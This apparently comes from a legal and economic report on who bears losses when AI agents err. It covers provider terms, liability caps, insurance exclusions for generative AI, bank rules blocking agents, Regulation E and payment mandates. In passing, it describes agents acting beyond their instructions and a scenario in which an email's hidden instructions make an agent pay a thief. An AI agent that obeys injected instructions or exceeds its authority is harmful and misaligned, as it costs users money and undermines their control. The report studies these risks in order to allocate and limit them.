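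The host needs its own copy of the messages, or a contract under which the provider preserves specified messages on request. The retailer should know whom to contact and when the messages will be deleted, because a request that arrives after that date is useless.

A detailed log can harm the people in it. The retailer's log would contain complaints, addresses and perhaps health information from customers who never chose the agent. It would also record what employees do all day. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens searched the data they copied for passwords, and a thief would find similar material in full logs of an agent's work. The host should remove passwords and tokens before saving an entry, restrict access to named investigators and record each time someone opens the full text.

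Preserving data for one dispute can override a company's promises to delete the data of users who aren't involved. In May 2025, the federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new output ended that September. A preservation requirement limited to the affected account and dates would intrude on far fewer people.

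Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The host may not want the vendor to read its standing instructions, and the retailer may not want either firm to see its rules for suspicious refunds. Each firm can keep its own full text and give the others a hash of it. If a dispute arises, an independent expert can read the text and check whether it matches the hash. The text stays secret until then, but this only works if the firm has kept it.

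### Srinivasan's case for mandatory traceability

The retailer can name the firms behind its refund agent, but identifying everyone involved becomes harder when agents choose other agents. Its agent might query a courier's agent about a parcel, and the courier's agent might query an address-checking agent from a company the retailer has never heard of. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that regulators should require traceability before such arrangements cause serious harm.

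She argues that existing legal doctrines fit these chains badly. Rules about defective components assume that someone selected the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its workers depends on finding out who authorised the act. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, and she says agents from different companies often leave no usable record of their exchanges.

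Srinivasan proposes that every handoff between agents leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A verifiable identity would connect each agent to its developer. Legislators would also decide how to divide liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports her demand for a record of instructions, since removing the record of what each component had received made the decisive step much harder to find. Firms have little incentive to keep such records voluntarily, because a firm pays to store a log that may become evidence against it, while the benefit may go to a stranger who has no contractual right to request it. If one firm keeps no records, the other firms' records may not be enough to show who did what.

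But even a complete log may not reveal the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that it can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". In and colleagues' specialists disagreed with one another, which makes this a serious concern. It counts more against treating an automatic verdict as proof than against keeping the evidence, because people can re-examine a log only if someone kept it.

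Objections about cost and privacy are harder to answer. Recording full instructions and outputs at every handoff would leave firms holding copies of personal data they might otherwise have discarded. People who run agents on their own computers would struggle to meet the same duties as a large host. A law that prescribed a technical format now could also lock in conventions that OpenTelemetry has not yet released.

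Srinivasan's own liability presumption might achieve part of her aim without a logging mandate. If the coordinating agent's developer had to pay unless it could show that another firm was at fault, it would have a reason to keep logs and demand them from the other firms. The presumption would help less if that developer were insolvent or impossible to identify.

Zhang and Xu propose a certification scheme that would require agents to be auditable only if they seek protected access to a vendor's application. This would spare other developers the requirement, but it would not help someone harmed by an agent that a vendor had admitted without requiring it to be auditable.

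A narrower mandate seems easier to justify than a full record of every exchange. Whenever agents or applications from different firms interact, it could require each firm to log the trace number, the agent's identity, the time, the action and a hash of the message. Only one firm would have to keep the full text, and only for consequential actions, such as paying money or changing someone else's record. In the Reyes merge, the vendor would keep its connector's reply and the host would keep the matching hash. If the reply included both dates of birth, the retailer would know that the host had received them and failed to pass them to the model.

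## Dividing losses by contract and insurance

If the logs show that the host dropped the dates of birth, the retailer knows which firm caused the bad merges. It may still recover little of its $60,000, because its contract with the host probably includes a liability cap, which limits what the host must pay. A warranty is a promise about what a product will do, and breaking it gives the customer a claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim, usually one brought by an outsider.

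### Terms for AI coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Treude started with an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants and added widely used tools from industry summaries. Some products had since closed, merged or changed names, and Treude kept only those with public terms. The terms for the nine tools comprised 14 documents, last accessed on February 12, 2026.

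Two researchers read the documents independently. They sorted clauses under ownership, responsibility and liability, data handling, and automated or delegated use, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

Providers generally give users any rights they have in the output and leave them responsible for checking it. GitHub, for example, requires users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights, and Replit accepts no responsibility for accuracy. Rights in the output are valuable to a programmer who wants to sell the code, but they don't help a retailer whose agent issues a refund by mistake.

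Several providers require users to indemnify them. Replit's users must cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's users must cover losses from unauthorised use, legal violations and content they submit, and JetBrains' users must cover claims about inputs and outputs. OpenAI, by contrast, offered business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

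The sample is small and uneven. It includes Anthropic's consumer terms but not its business terms, and only a 2023 service-level agreement for Amazon's tool, so it can't show what a company gets under a negotiated contract. Treude's broader criticism, that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, is still persuasive. That approach made sense when a programmer accepted each suggestion, but it fits less well when an agent merges 1,200 records overnight.

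### Who answers for an agent's actions

Newer terms mention actions explicitly and still make the user responsible for them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what agents called Dots do and share on their behalf. Users must set limits, review actions and provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. They are also responsible for transactions and must promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

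A separate section covers apps that connect ChatGPT to other companies' software. Users are "solely responsible" for the actions they take through these apps, and OpenAI does not verify apps made by third parties. A vendor that builds such an app accepts OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which make it responsible for the security of its own interface. OpenAI thus has terms with both the firm using the app and the vendor that built it, and accepts little responsibility for what passes between them.

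Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" to include operating software and interacting with other systems. Users are responsible for all of them and acknowledge that actions may contain errors or turn out differently from what they intended. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, but this doesn't help if a refund has already gone out.

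These consumer terms can matter to a business because they govern Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork on individual plans, and apply to Claude Pro even when an organisation uses it. An employee who connects a personal subscription to the retailer's records may therefore be doing so under much weaker terms than the retailer would have accepted.

The table compares the main standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025 online version) cover business customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals outside Europe.

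| Terms | Responsibility for actions | Warranty | Indemnity | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Customer answers for all activity under its account | "As is" | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, business | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Service will materially match its documentation | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims | Amount paid in the previous 12 months |
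| Anthropic, consumer | User answers for all actions | "As is" | User covers Anthropic | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, consumer | User answers for the actions of Dots and related features | "As is" | Business users cover OpenAI | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |

For someone who pays $20 a month, the consumer cap is $120 at Anthropic and $240 at OpenAI. Google appears to use a similar measure for developers. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes a Google clause that limits liability to 12 months' payments for its Gemini programming interface. Google can choose to supply the service again instead of paying.

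OpenAI's documentation warranty could help a business that buys an agent directly from it. If the documentation promised that the agent would pause before every payment and it paid without pausing, the customer could claim that OpenAI breached the warranty. Anthropic's "as is" terms give a customer less basis for such a claim. In either case, a customer should save the documentation as it stood when the agent acted.

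Providers' indemnities cover claims such as copyright infringement, but would not cover a mistaken refund. Even for copyright, both companies exclude some claims involving products they did not supply. An agent that works in another firm's application always involves such a product, so its user has reason to check how far the exclusion extends. OpenAI also excludes test versions from its indemnities, and its May 2025 agreement rules out any liability for those versions.

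OpenAI's agreement requires a host that builds on its models to cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the host's application, and the liability cap does not apply to this obligation. Anthropic requires less, mainly cover for claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks its policies. If the gym-goer who lost a place sued the model provider, the host could therefore have to pay.

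Such contracts do not bind the gym-goer, who never agreed to them. When a user accepts "responsibility" for an agent's actions, the provider gains a defence against claims by that user, but an outsider such as the gym-goer can still sue any firm the law allows them to.

*Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026), a Politico comparison of the British and American terms, found that Meta takes responsibility for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain than in the United States. Meta had revised the terms in talks with Britain's competition regulator before the November launch, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), but the regulator did not detail the changes. Meta could evidently offer the same kind of agent on more generous terms, which weakens any claim that only the American terms are workable.

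*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that users of Moltbook, Meta's social network for AI agents, are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do there.

Some purchases are protected separately. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout* reports that Muse pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Link covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. A shopper might be able to return an unwanted coat, but Link's protection doesn't cover a message that Muse sent to the wrong person.

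### What the retailer could recover

Suppose the host and the records vendor each cap their liability at 12 months' fees, as the business terms above do. The retailer pays the host $1,000 a month and the vendor $2,000, so the caps are $12,000 and $24,000. The model provider has no contract with the retailer.

| Firm at fault | Most the retailer can recover by contract | Least it must bear |
|---|---|---|
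| Host only | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Vendor only | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Host and vendor | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Model provider only | Nothing, unless the host answers for its supplier | $60,000, or $48,000 if the host does |

The retailer could easily recover less than these maximums. It must first show that the host broke a promise or a legal duty, which is difficult if the contract sold the agent "as is" and made the retailer responsible for everything the agent does. Some laws override such terms, but they usually protect business customers less than consumers.

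If the cap depends on fees already paid, it is also lowest early in the contract, when an accident may be most likely. Employees are still learning how to instruct the agent, and nobody has yet seen how it handles unusual records. A retailer three months into its contract has paid the host $3,000 and can recover no more than that, so the retailer bears at least $57,000 of the loss.

Exclusions can reduce the claim further. Anthropic's business terms exclude indirect losses, including lost data. A host with similar terms could argue that the $36,000 spent repairing records is excluded. That argument makes no difference under a $12,000 cap, because the $24,000 in refunds already exceeds it, but it matters if the retailer negotiates a higher cap.

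### Clauses that would change the result

The next table assumes that only the host is at fault and that the retailer can prove its claim. The retailer has paid for a full year in every row except the second.

| Contract | Loss left with the retailer | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cap | $48,000 | Nothing |
| Standard cap, three months into the contract | $57,000 | Nothing |
| Cap of three times the annual fee | $24,000 | A higher fee |
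| Cap of $60,000, but repairs excluded as lost data | $36,000 | A higher fee |
| Cap of $60,000, with refunds and repairs both listed as recoverable | $0 | Probably the largest increase in the fee |
| Standard cap, plus an unlimited indemnity for outsiders' claims | $48,000 | A higher fee, with no benefit for this loss |
| Standard cap, plus the vendor's promise to restore bad merges free of charge | $12,000 | The vendor's storage and staff time |

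The unlimited indemnity does not change the result, because no outsider has sued. The retailer lost its own money and paid to repair its own records, so it needs a promise that the host will reimburse these losses directly. The indemnity would help if, for example, the agent sent one customer's medical details to another and the first customer sued.

Restoring the records reduces the total loss, so this clause may be the best value in the table. The vendor can keep the original records and reverse the merges in bulk, probably for much less than the $30 each that the retailer would spend. The host's cap covers half of the remaining $24,000 in refunds.

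Another useful clause lifts the cap for gross negligence, meaning a serious disregard of obvious risks. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has this exception, but Anthropic's business terms exempt only the indemnities from the cap. A host that kept an agent running after repeated reports of bad merges might lose its cap under a contract with the gross negligence exception. The clause is easy to request, but gross negligence can be expensive to prove, and a single overlooked bug probably wouldn't qualify.

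The retailer should also have the host warrant in the contract that it will hold refunds above a stated threshold for approval. A host that already has this control gives up little by promising it.

A higher cap is harder to obtain. Suppose one customer in 50 has a $60,000 accident each year. Raising the cap from $12,000 to $60,000 would cost the host another $48,000 per accident, or an average of $960 a year for each customer. To cover that, the host would need to charge each customer about $80 a month more, an 8% increase, before adding any profit.

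That average does not show the risk of a faulty update that reaches every customer at once. If 1,000 customers each lost $60,000, the standard caps would limit the host's liability to $12 million, equal to its annual revenue from those customers. With the higher cap, the host would owe the full $60 million. If it paid its model provider $200 a month per customer, it could recover at most $2.4 million from the provider, even if the model caused every loss.

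Gabison and Xian similarly say that providers are reluctant because they can't anticipate how customers will use an agent and don't want to take on risks they can't quantify. This is a fair argument against unlimited liability, but it is weaker against liability for a fixed amount on a defined task, because a host that knows the agent can refund only $800 a day can estimate its exposure.

A large bank can ask for these changes before it signs. A retailer paying $12,000 a year will usually have to accept the standard terms. Anthropic, for example, accepts a customer's amendment only in a document both sides have signed. The host has more influence over the model provider than the retailer does, particularly if it spends millions and could switch models, but it may use that influence to protect itself without passing any benefit on to its customers.

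The small retailer can still keep its possible losses within the existing cap, which is a cheap alternative. If the agent were limited to $800 in refunds and 50 merges a day, five days of constant mistakes would cost $11,500. That is below the host's $12,000 cap, so the retailer could recover all of it if it could prove its claim. Checking the agent's work every week may therefore be worth more than months of negotiation over a clause.

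### Exclusions for generative AI

In the United States, a general liability policy would not normally reimburse the retailer for refunds it sent by mistake, whether or not the policy mentioned AI. These policies cover claims from other people for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

Insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three new exclusion forms dated January 2026.

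| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system or model trained on data that can "create content or responses". CG 40 48 uses the same definition. The model behind the refund agent easily fits this definition because it writes the requests that the host carries out.

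The wording does not require the policyholder to have used the AI. If a supplier's agent sent the retailer false safety information about a heater and the heater started a fire, an insurer could try to rely on the exclusion even though the retailer had no agent of its own. If a refund agent wrote to a customer's employer accusing the customer of fraud, the customer could bring a libel claim that the policy would have covered without CG 40 47 or CG 40 48.

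Insurers choose whether to add these forms. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes the general liability exclusion as optional, and the insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in the same article that no leading case yet indicated how courts would interpret them.

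Exclusions in other policies could matter more to the retailer's $60,000. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology errors-and-omissions policies, which insure against claims over faulty technology products or services, could traditionally cover software failures. A host would look to this cover if the retailer sued it. But the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI, designed for errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies. A host whose policy contained it might have to pay a claim itself.

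Some exclusions are also broader than ISO's. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Read literally, it could exclude a claim about something else because an employee used AI to draft one email in the dispute.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Lam argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. McMullin said that most AI litigation so far had concerned issues like intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, which gives insurers little experience with agents that pay the wrong people. But she expected some insurers to charge for the risk instead of excluding it, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to businesses that use it everywhere.

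### Policies written for AI and agents

A few companies already sell this kind of insurance. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian firm, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that covers claims arising when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits against it.

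An audit gives the insurer some evidence when it lacks a history of claims. A policy based on performance also needs a measured baseline. If the agent mishandled 2% of complaints in tests and then 2% in use, the insurer could argue that the agent had performed as expected. The retailer would do better with a policy that pays for specified mistakes, such as refunds to the wrong customer, regardless of how often they happen.

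The retailer also needs insurance for its own losses, as well as for claims against it. Jones Day notes that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI, but a mistaken refund doesn't interrupt the business. A cyber policy may also pay only after a security breach, and an ordinary mistake by an agent the retailer allowed to act would not count as one. A prompt injection might, so the retailer should ask the insurer about both.

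Suppose the retailer can buy a policy that covers the agent's mistakes for $3,000 a year, with a $10,000 deductible. After the host pays its $12,000, the insurer would pay $38,000 of the remaining $48,000. On average, the retailer would recover its premiums only if such an accident happened more often than about once every 13 years. A retailer that could absorb a $48,000 loss might reasonably decline the policy, but one that would have to close has good reason to buy it.

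The host's insurance matters too, because a $60,000 cap is worthless if the host can't pay. The retailer can ask for proof that the host has errors-and-omissions cover and written confirmation that the policy doesn't exclude AI. All the host's customers may have to share the policy's total limit. If the same faulty update harms 1,000 of them, a $5 million policy provides only $5,000 each. Before renewing its own policies, the retailer should tell its broker what the agent can do and ask the insurer to say in writing whether it would pay for the 300 refunds and the 1,200 merges.

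## Letting an agent move money

The retailer's refund agent can send money only to customers who have already paid, but an agent that can log in to a bank account can send money to anyone. In October and November 2026, large American banks blocked outside agents from customers' accounts and changed their terms so that customers bear the loss if an agent gets in anyway. Federal law overrides some of those terms for consumers, but it protects a business like the retailer much less.

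### Restrictions in October, new terms in November

JPMorgan Chase appears to have moved first. CNBC reported on October 13 that the bank was blocking personal agents such as Muse and Instinct from direct access to accounts, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean article that collects the American coverage. Other banks followed within days:

| Bank | What it did |
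|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | In October, blocked outside agents while it builds its own tools to protect customers |
| Bank of America | In October, limited agents' access to deposits and asked customers not to share bank passwords with AI assistants |
| Citi | In October, said third-party agents may not log in or carry out transactions; in November, made customers responsible for agents that they let in |
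| PNC | On November 18, changed its terms to disclaim responsibility for such agents |
| Citizens | In November, emailed customers that they answer for everything an AI assistant does |
| Wells Fargo | From November 24, may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may block agents |

The brokerage Charles Schwab also refuses to let outside agents move money and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Robinhood, another brokerage, instead gives agents separate accounts but leaves the customer with all the risk of the agents' orders, Pape reported in June in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026).

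The banks still let approved connectors read balances, so an agent can tell a customer that a savings account elsewhere pays more, but the customer has to make the transfer. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks that block Muse are also helping to design an official connection for it, so agents may later be able to make transfers themselves.

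A bank that bans agents still needs terms about what they do, because it can't always tell an agent from the customer, so some will get through. The new terms specify who pays when that happens.

### Section 4 of Citibank's agreement

Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) covers wires and several other types of transfer that customers request through Citi's website or app. Its new section 4 cautions customers against using third-party agents. A customer who uses one is "solely responsible" for every instruction the agent gives the bank. Citi will treat those instructions as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" from the customer. It will also treat any transfer the agent starts as "initiated by me and authorized directly by me", and accepts no duty to investigate whether that is true.

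The words "initiated by me" matter because federal law limits a consumer's losses when someone else starts a transfer without authority. Section 4 is meant to settle who started the transfer, and whether they had authority, in the bank's favour before any dispute begins.

Citi has a practical reason for ignoring the customer's prompts, since it never receives them. At a banking conference in November, speakers discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) says that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This is a good reason for Citi to act on an instruction that looks valid, but a weaker one for refusing to investigate afterwards, when the customer may be able to produce the agent host's log.

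Section 4 applies to an agent "acting on my behalf", which arguably doesn't describe one that a thief has taken over. Citi's separate user agreement for online banking (2026) covers that case. If the login details that a customer gave an agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorised. The customer is also responsible when an agent misreads something, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence about leaked login details has no such exception.

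Citi can block an agent at any time without notice, but it makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent. The new section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted to make clear that customers who let third-party agents into their accounts are responsible for what happens through them, Song reported.

### Unauthorised transfers under Regulation E

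The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who move money electronically, for example with a debit card or through a bank's app. Regulation E contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it.

A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone other than the consumer initiated it.
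2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception applies when the consumer has given someone an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account, and can include an online banking password. If that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable under the official interpretation until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. The interpretation gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and does not mention AI agents.

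If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the consumer reports it:

| When the consumer reports a stolen access device | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

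The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the consumer makes a claim in time, the bank must investigate it, usually within 10 business days, or within 45 days if it returns the money provisionally. Carelessness doesn't raise the consumer's share of the loss. Someone who writes a PIN on a debit card has the same liability limits as someone who memorises it.

The Act also prohibits any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. In 2021 the CFPB wrote that a bank could not rely on an agreement that removed Regulation E's protection from consumers who had shared account information with a third party. Citi's terms raise a very similar question.

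But the prohibition protects only rights that the consumer has. If the exception for a shared access device applies, the consumer has no right to a refund, and Citi's terms only repeat the law. Otherwise, the terms can't take the refund away. The terms probably matter most when a dispute arises and nobody knows whether the exception applies, or when customers read them and never complain. No court or regulator appears to have tested terms like these, as 송 noted in November.

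### A misreading, a manipulation and a theft

Suppose a consumer with a personal account gives an agent the bank password and asks it to pay a plumber $500.

In the simplest case, the agent misreads the $500 bill and sends $5,000. The bank has two arguments. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Perplexity's shopping assistant under a different statute, then the consumer initiated the transfer. If the firm that runs the agent initiated it, the exception applies because the consumer gave that firm the password. Either way, the consumer probably bears the extra $4,500 unless the plumber returns it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents retail banks, which benefit from that reading, but the official interpretation supports it.

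The consumer could then try to recover the $4,500 from the agent host, but the liability cap in the host's consumer terms would probably leave much of it unrecovered. OpenAI's terms also tell users to contact their bank about payment errors, but Citi's terms treat those payments as authorised.

The hardest case is when a thief sends the consumer an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by paying $5,000 into the thief's account. The bank can again argue that the consumer gave the password to the agent host, whose agent then exceeded its authority. The consumer can reply that the thief initiated the transfer, using the agent as an instrument, and that nobody gave the thief the password. The CFPB has said that a transfer is unauthorised when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing login details and then uses them, but in this case the thief never held the details.

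The closest comparison may be with people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money themselves. Regulation E generally doesn't protect them, because they initiated the transfer. A court might see no reason to give a consumer more protection because the fraudster deceived their agent instead of them. But people who are tricked directly chose to make the payment the fraudster wanted, whereas this consumer chose only to pay a plumber. The consumer's argument seems fairer, but the bank's is closer to the wording of the exception.

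In the last case, a thief breaks into the host's systems, takes the stored password and sends $5,000 without using the agent. The consumer gave the password to the host, not to the thief, so the exception shouldn't apply. A consumer who reports the theft within two business days of learning of it should lose at most $50. Citi's sentence on leaked login details conflicts with federal law most clearly in this case.

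| What went wrong | Consumer's loss under Citi's terms | Probable loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends $5,000 instead of $500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a thief $5,000 | $5,000 | Unsettled: $5,000, or no more than $50 |
| A thief steals the password and sends $5,000 | $5,000 | No more than $50 |

The last two $50 figures assume a prompt report. Consumers who stop using an agent should tell the bank as well as the host. If the host keeps the password and its agent pays someone the following week, that payment is unauthorised only if the consumer has already told the bank.

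### Wires and business accounts

Regulation E covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover the retailer's business account, so none of the limits above applies.

State law governs most wire transfers, even from a personal account, through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, a customer can be liable for a wire they never authorised if the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, and the bank followed it in good faith.

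The customer can avoid that liability by proving that the thief got in neither through someone the customer had trusted with payments nor through a source the customer controlled. A customer who gave the password to an agent host would struggle to prove this if the thief took it from the host.

The wording of Citibank's agreement follows these rules closely. Customers acknowledge that its security procedure is "commercially reasonable" and accept responsibility for transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", as far as the law permits. Many of the transfers it covers are wires, so section 4 has a stronger legal basis here than it would for debit-card payments. Consumers sending money abroad have some additional federal rights, which the agreement acknowledges.

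New York's attorney general has disputed the boundary between the two sets of rules in a case against the same bank. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York let the attorney general argue that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers part of what happens when a consumer requests a wire online, and Citibank appealed. A consumer who loses money through a wire should check how that appeal ended before accepting that only state law applies.

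### Security, cheap deposits and the regulators

Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan told investors "rogue agents" could number in the thousands. Bank of America said it would restrict agents' access until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with the firms behind agents so that consumers don't lose track of funds an agent has moved.

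These concerns are reasonable. A customer who loses $5,000 will call the bank first, whoever caused the loss, and the bank earns nothing from the agent. Banks also have little evidence about how often agents go wrong. Axios reported in October that banks had found agents in customers' accounts, some of them acting beyond their instructions, but Beliūnas noted that the report's most alarming claims had not been verified.

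Critics suspect another motive, which is to stop agents from moving customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest. An economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move the money into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Apollo's economist added that banks use these deposits to fund loans, so losing them suddenly could affect the wider financial system.

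PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing its own service, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' money, so the bank doesn't object to software moving deposits if the software is its own. That supports the critics, but the security problem is still real, and a bank can test and monitor its own software in ways it can't test Meta's. A bank concerned only with security could admit an outside agent that identified itself, accepted a low daily limit and asked the customer to approve each payment in the bank's app. If banks refuse agents that meet such conditions, the critics will have a much stronger case.

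Regulators have so far said little in public. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June, Representative Bill Foster asked whether there was enough legal certainty for when an agent's payment "goes off the rails". Bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve about agents in the autumn. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

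On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' new liability policies on agents were unfair. Lawyers also expect lawsuits over how far existing consumer protection extends, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### One purchase through a signed mandate

Much of this uncertainty arises because the bank can't see what the customer asked for. Several payment schemes are designed to provide evidence of the request. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what a shopper or a shop agreed to, with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change.

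Suppose a shopper tells an agent: "Buy me a grey winter coat, size medium, for under $150, by Friday. I want to be able to return it." The invented retailer sells such a coat for $129. Under the first version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate, which sets out the kind of product, the price limit, the need for a refund and an expiry date. It also restates the request as the agent understood it. The shopper checks the mandate and signs it with a key held on a phone.

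2. The agent searches while the shopper does something else. It finds the retailer's coat and asks for a price.

3. The retailer prepares a cart with the exact coat, the total and the refund terms, and signs it. The retailer thereby commits itself to that offer. If it doubts that the cart matches the mandate, it can ask the shopper to confirm.

4. A wallet or similar service that holds the shopper's card supplies a token, a substitute for the card number, to the retailer's payment processor.

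5. The processor sends the payment request to the card network and the shopper's bank with a Payment Mandate, which discloses that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the shopper to confirm.

If the shopper had stayed to watch, they would have signed the retailer's cart itself. The signed cart is called a Cart Mandate. Because it names the coat and the price, it is much better evidence of consent than an Intent Mandate for "a nice coat", which would prove very little.

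A signature also can't prove that the shopper understood the mandate. If the agent restates "grey" as "grey or navy" and the shopper signs without noticing, the agent's mistake is recorded as the shopper's instruction. Approval requests that employees click through have the same weakness, and the mandate's stronger cryptography doesn't remove it.

Suppose the shopper pays by debit card and the agent spends $190 despite the $150 limit. The mandate proves that the agent exceeded its authority, but under Regulation E, a consumer who gave someone an access device is usually liable even if that person spends more than the consumer authorized. The shopper could therefore have no right to a refund from the bank, though the mandate would help in a claim against the agent host. A token that stops working above $150 would protect the shopper better than proof of the limit.

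The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in September 2025, uses a payment token to limit what an agent can spend. The agent opens a checkout with the retailer, which returns the items, taxes and delivery options. After the shopper confirms the purchase, a payment company issues a token that works only for that retailer, up to a stated amount and until a stated time. A charge of $190 against a $150 token should fail, but the token would not prevent a $129 charge for a coat of the wrong colour.

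Visa and Mastercard have added agents to their existing card systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check the signature on an agent's request, much as Web Bot Auth does. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each registered agent tokens tied to that agent, so the shopper's bank can tell an agent's purchase from the shopper's own. American Express's ACE scheme combines a structured record of what the shopper wants with spending limits and tokens. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that the company is also introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases that agents make.

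### Who bears a disputed charge

When a shopper disputes a card payment for a coat, the shopper's bank can reverse it through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's bank and usually from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence. The outcome depends on what went wrong with the coat.

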